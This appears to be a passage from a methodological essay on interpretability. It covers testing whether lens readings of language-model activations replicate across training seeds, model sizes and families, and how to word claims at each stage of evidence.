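Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. A reading that appears at the last checkpoint but at none of the previous ten may reflect only the last stretch of training. If it appears at all eleven, that is reassuring but not strong evidence, because the checkpoints come from a single run and share nearly everything.

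Retraining a model with a new seed changes its starting weights and the order of its training data. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues argued for such runs in 2021, when most research on BERT used the single copy that Google had released. In *The MultiBERTs*, they distinguish claims about an artifact (one particular trained model) from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 BERTs that differed only in their seeds so that other researchers could test claims about the procedure.

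They also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate the uncertainty. It draws a random sample of the seeds, with replacement, and a separate random sample of the test items, computes the average result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which seeds and items the researchers happened to have.

Without this step, a large number of prompts can obscure how few models were tested. Suppose five seeds of the invented model give " prison" on 16, 14, 13, 4 and 1 of the same 20 prompts. The overall rate is 48%. Treating the 100 readings as independent gives a standard error of 5 points, but calculating it from the spread between seeds gives about 15. Adding prompts wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only five models.

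In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size. They trained new probes on each model for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. The probes' scores developed similarly across seeds.

Individual answers varied far more. The researchers compared multiple-choice answers between seeds using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

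κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, p_e is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means two seeds give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

A word in one cell for one prompt is more like a single answer than a probe's average score, so it may well differ between seeds even when the models have learned the same things. Models with different seeds may also store information along different directions, even when their probe scores are stable. Dingeto's probes, mentioned earlier, failed when transferred to a copy with another seed, although the information was there. Whoever found the word therefore has to fit a new lens for each seed.

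Two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers that had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A single released model could be such an outlier, although poor benchmark scores would usually reveal it. Larger models could be more or less consistent across seeds than these. Few developers release several seeds of a large model, so a claim about one is usually limited to the particular trained model that was tested.

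### Matching layers and words between models

Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers. The usual solution is to match them by relative depth:

ℓ′ = ℓ · L′ / L

where L and L′ are the numbers of layers in the two models. Layers 20 to 26 of 40 correspond to layers 32 to 42 of 64. *JLence*, a personal code repository that repeats Anthropic's J-lens experiments on four small Qwen and Gemma models, does this for its interventions. It edits layers 9 to 19 in models with about 28 layers, and layers 14 to 29 in a model with 42.

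The match between models is only approximate. On a question whose answer is Paris, the repository's J-lens ranked "Paris" near the top in the smallest Qwen model between roughly 25% and 46% of the depth. In Gemma-2-9B, the word reached first place at about 60% of the depth. Before looking for " prison", the finder can choose each model's layer range using prompts whose unspoken word is known, such as "spider".

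A deeper model also gives a word more layers in which to appear. One way to avoid this is to read the same number of relative depths in every model.

Words are harder than layers to match across models because a synonym may be one token in one vocabulary and two in another. The word set should therefore contain only words that are single tokens in every model tested. A template lens is an alternative for longer phrases. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes one for Qwen 3.6 27B that covers more than 13,000 words and phrases, including "New Zealand".

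Ranks don't transfer directly between models either, because the top ten tokens are nearly five times as large a share of a 32,000-token vocabulary as of a 150,000-token one. Measuring the control words' hit rate separately in each model, and using it to set the number of hits needed, corrects for this.

### Results that recurred and results that didn't

In 2025 Lindsey ran a test like the citrus experiment on Claude models and found that they represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. A later replication of the test found the difference in all 14 open models it covered, which came from three families and had 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. It also used a stricter baseline, comparing each word with unrelated words instead of with zero, and searched the same 19 relative depths in every model.

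The original result's trend across models didn't recur. Less capable Claude models had shown a larger difference, but the open models showed no clear trend with size. The effect did appear in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which supports the finding but weakens its most interesting explanation, that a model might be monitoring its own thoughts. The group that ran the replication thinks a simpler mechanism is more likely, in which the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to.

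In the Gemma models, a few dimensions with enormous values made the results very noisy until the researchers subtracted the average activation. Without this step, they might have reported that the effect doesn't exist in Gemma. When a result fails to replicate on a new model, researchers therefore need to check that the method works on that model.

*JLence* reports that five of Anthropic's six main findings recurred in its models. In one of them, swapping "France" for "China" again changed the answers to several questions at once. As a control, *JLence* applied the same edit to a prompt about Germany, where the answer should have stayed "Berlin". The control held in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It failed in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and in Gemma-2-9B, which changed its answer to "Beijing" with a probability of 0.72. In those two models, the edit labelled "France" was an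 edit to European countries in general.

The sixth finding was that the J-lens directions matter for some tasks and not for others. Changing "Spanish" to "French" had left Claude Sonnet 4.5's Spanish continuation intact, but in the smaller models it turned the continuation into French. The repository attributes this difference to size. That is plausible, but the repository tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, and its largest model comes from a different family than the 7-billion-parameter one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open how its findings change with size. Testing several sizes from one family would help separate the effect of size from that of model family.

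*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failures to generalise. It tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, is based on the logit lens. It compares token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen, which is supposed to make answers more factual. The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family.

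On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 26% to 32%. Among nine other models, it helped one, made no difference to five and harmed three. Pythia, the one it helped, did worse with DoLa on a second test. These comparisons favoured DoLa because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings for each model using the same score they reported.

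They suspect that the method's assumption that the right answer emerges gradually over the layers is false for most models. When they applied the logit lens, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an early layer did little to distinguish them. The other two methods, which build a steering vector from examples of a task, also worked well in some models and poorly in others.

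None of this refutes the original result, which Da Silva and colleagues reproduced, although the gain was smaller after they corrected the original paper's calculation. Similarly, if " prison" did not appear in Gemma, that would not affect the claim about the invented model. It would only rule out the claim that language models in general behave this way.

### Agreement between models that read the same text

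Replicating a reading in several model families also has limits as evidence. Most large models train on overlapping collections of web text, so they learn many of the same associations. If "never leaves the building" often appears near "prison" on the web, five models from five companies will all connect them. Their agreement would be good evidence against a fault in one lens or an effect of one developer's tokeniser, but almost no evidence that the models share a view about assistants, because ordinary co-occurrence would produce the same agreement.

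Models also learn from text written by or about other models. *JLence* reports that when Google's Gemma-2-9B was asked who it was, it answered "Assistant", while the J-lens gave "ChatGPT", OpenAI's product, a probability of 0.95. The repository attributes this to the training data. If " prison" appeared in readings from several chat models when they were asked about themselves, they could all have learned it from the same stories about trapped AI systems.

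Counting models can also overstate the number of independent tests. For example, six of the eight models in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* belong to the Qwen family. The best evidence would come from a model trained on text without the suspected association. Small models trained on filtered text could provide that evidence, but few exist.

### Using open models to explain closed ones

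Researchers often want to make claims about commercial models whose activations they can't read. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well an open model can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of the two answers. To measure how much an answer depended on each sentence, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

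They compared each pair of models by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that the other's account for:

| What they compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Answers | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of deleting a word | 0.168 |

Models that give the same answers can therefore disagree about which parts of the text matter, especially about single words. But part of the gap arises because two models that both answer correctly will agree strongly across a mix of "yes" and "no" questions. When Chlenski and colleagues considered only questions whose correct answer was "yes", agreement was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deleted sentences. For "no" questions, the gap disappeared, with agreement at 0.407 for answers and 0.429 for deleted sentences.

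The open models distributed their attention over the text in nearly the same way, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how another responded to deletions. Finding the same pattern inside two models therefore doesn't show that it has the same effect in both.

An open model can still be useful on some prompts. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5 14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for counting shared words alone. On the other prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Chlenski and colleagues advise measuring the match between models for each claim instead of assuming it.

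Someone who finds " prison" could ask an open and a closed model whether the assistant in the story would leave through an open door, then delete "never leaves the building" and compare how each model's answer probabilities change. This requires a service that provides those probabilities, which the Claude and GPT-5 families didn't do at the time of the study. Even a close match would show only that the phrase affects both models' answers similarly, not that the closed model has " prison" anywhere in its activations.

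### Wording the claim

Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for validating them. He would run it early in an investigation and treat an interesting readout as some, but not conclusive, evidence for what it suggests. A report should make clear whether a result generated a hypothesis or validated one. For " prison", the first grid only generated a hypothesis.

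These sentences show what the finder could write at each stage, with invented numbers:

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A sighting | "While exploring 800 cells for one prompt, we saw ' prison' ranked third by a logit lens at layer 23, in the last position. We chose the word after seeing it and haven't tested it on other prompts." |
| Stable across prompts | "In this model, a J-lens ranked ' prison' or a listed synonym in the top ten for 7 of 10 new texts saying that someone never leaves a building. Control words did so on 5% of texts. We fixed the words, layers and pass mark beforehand." |
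| Causal support | "Removing the ' prison' direction from layers 15 to 37 lowered the probability that the assistant leaves from 62% to 41%. Control directions of the same length left it between 55% and 66%. The effect was similar for a lighthouse keeper." |
| General across models | "The prompt test passed in five of six models from three families, with a lens fitted separately for each. All six trained largely on web text, so a common association in that text could explain the result." |

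Each sentence states what the researcher did and what they compared it with. None says that a model "thinks", "believes" or "regards" anything, because none of these tests measures an attitude. The stages can come in a different order. A result can have strong causal support in one model without having been tested in another, and the wording should then be "this model", with its name and version. A claim about "models trained this way" requires results from several seeds, and a claim about "language models" requires results from several model families.

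The broad claim also needs a sentence, even if it fails: "On 30 new prompts about assistants that didn't mention confinement, the same test gave no hits, so the true rate is probably below 9.5%." Without it, readers could assume that the successful test about buildings also confirmed the claim about assistants.
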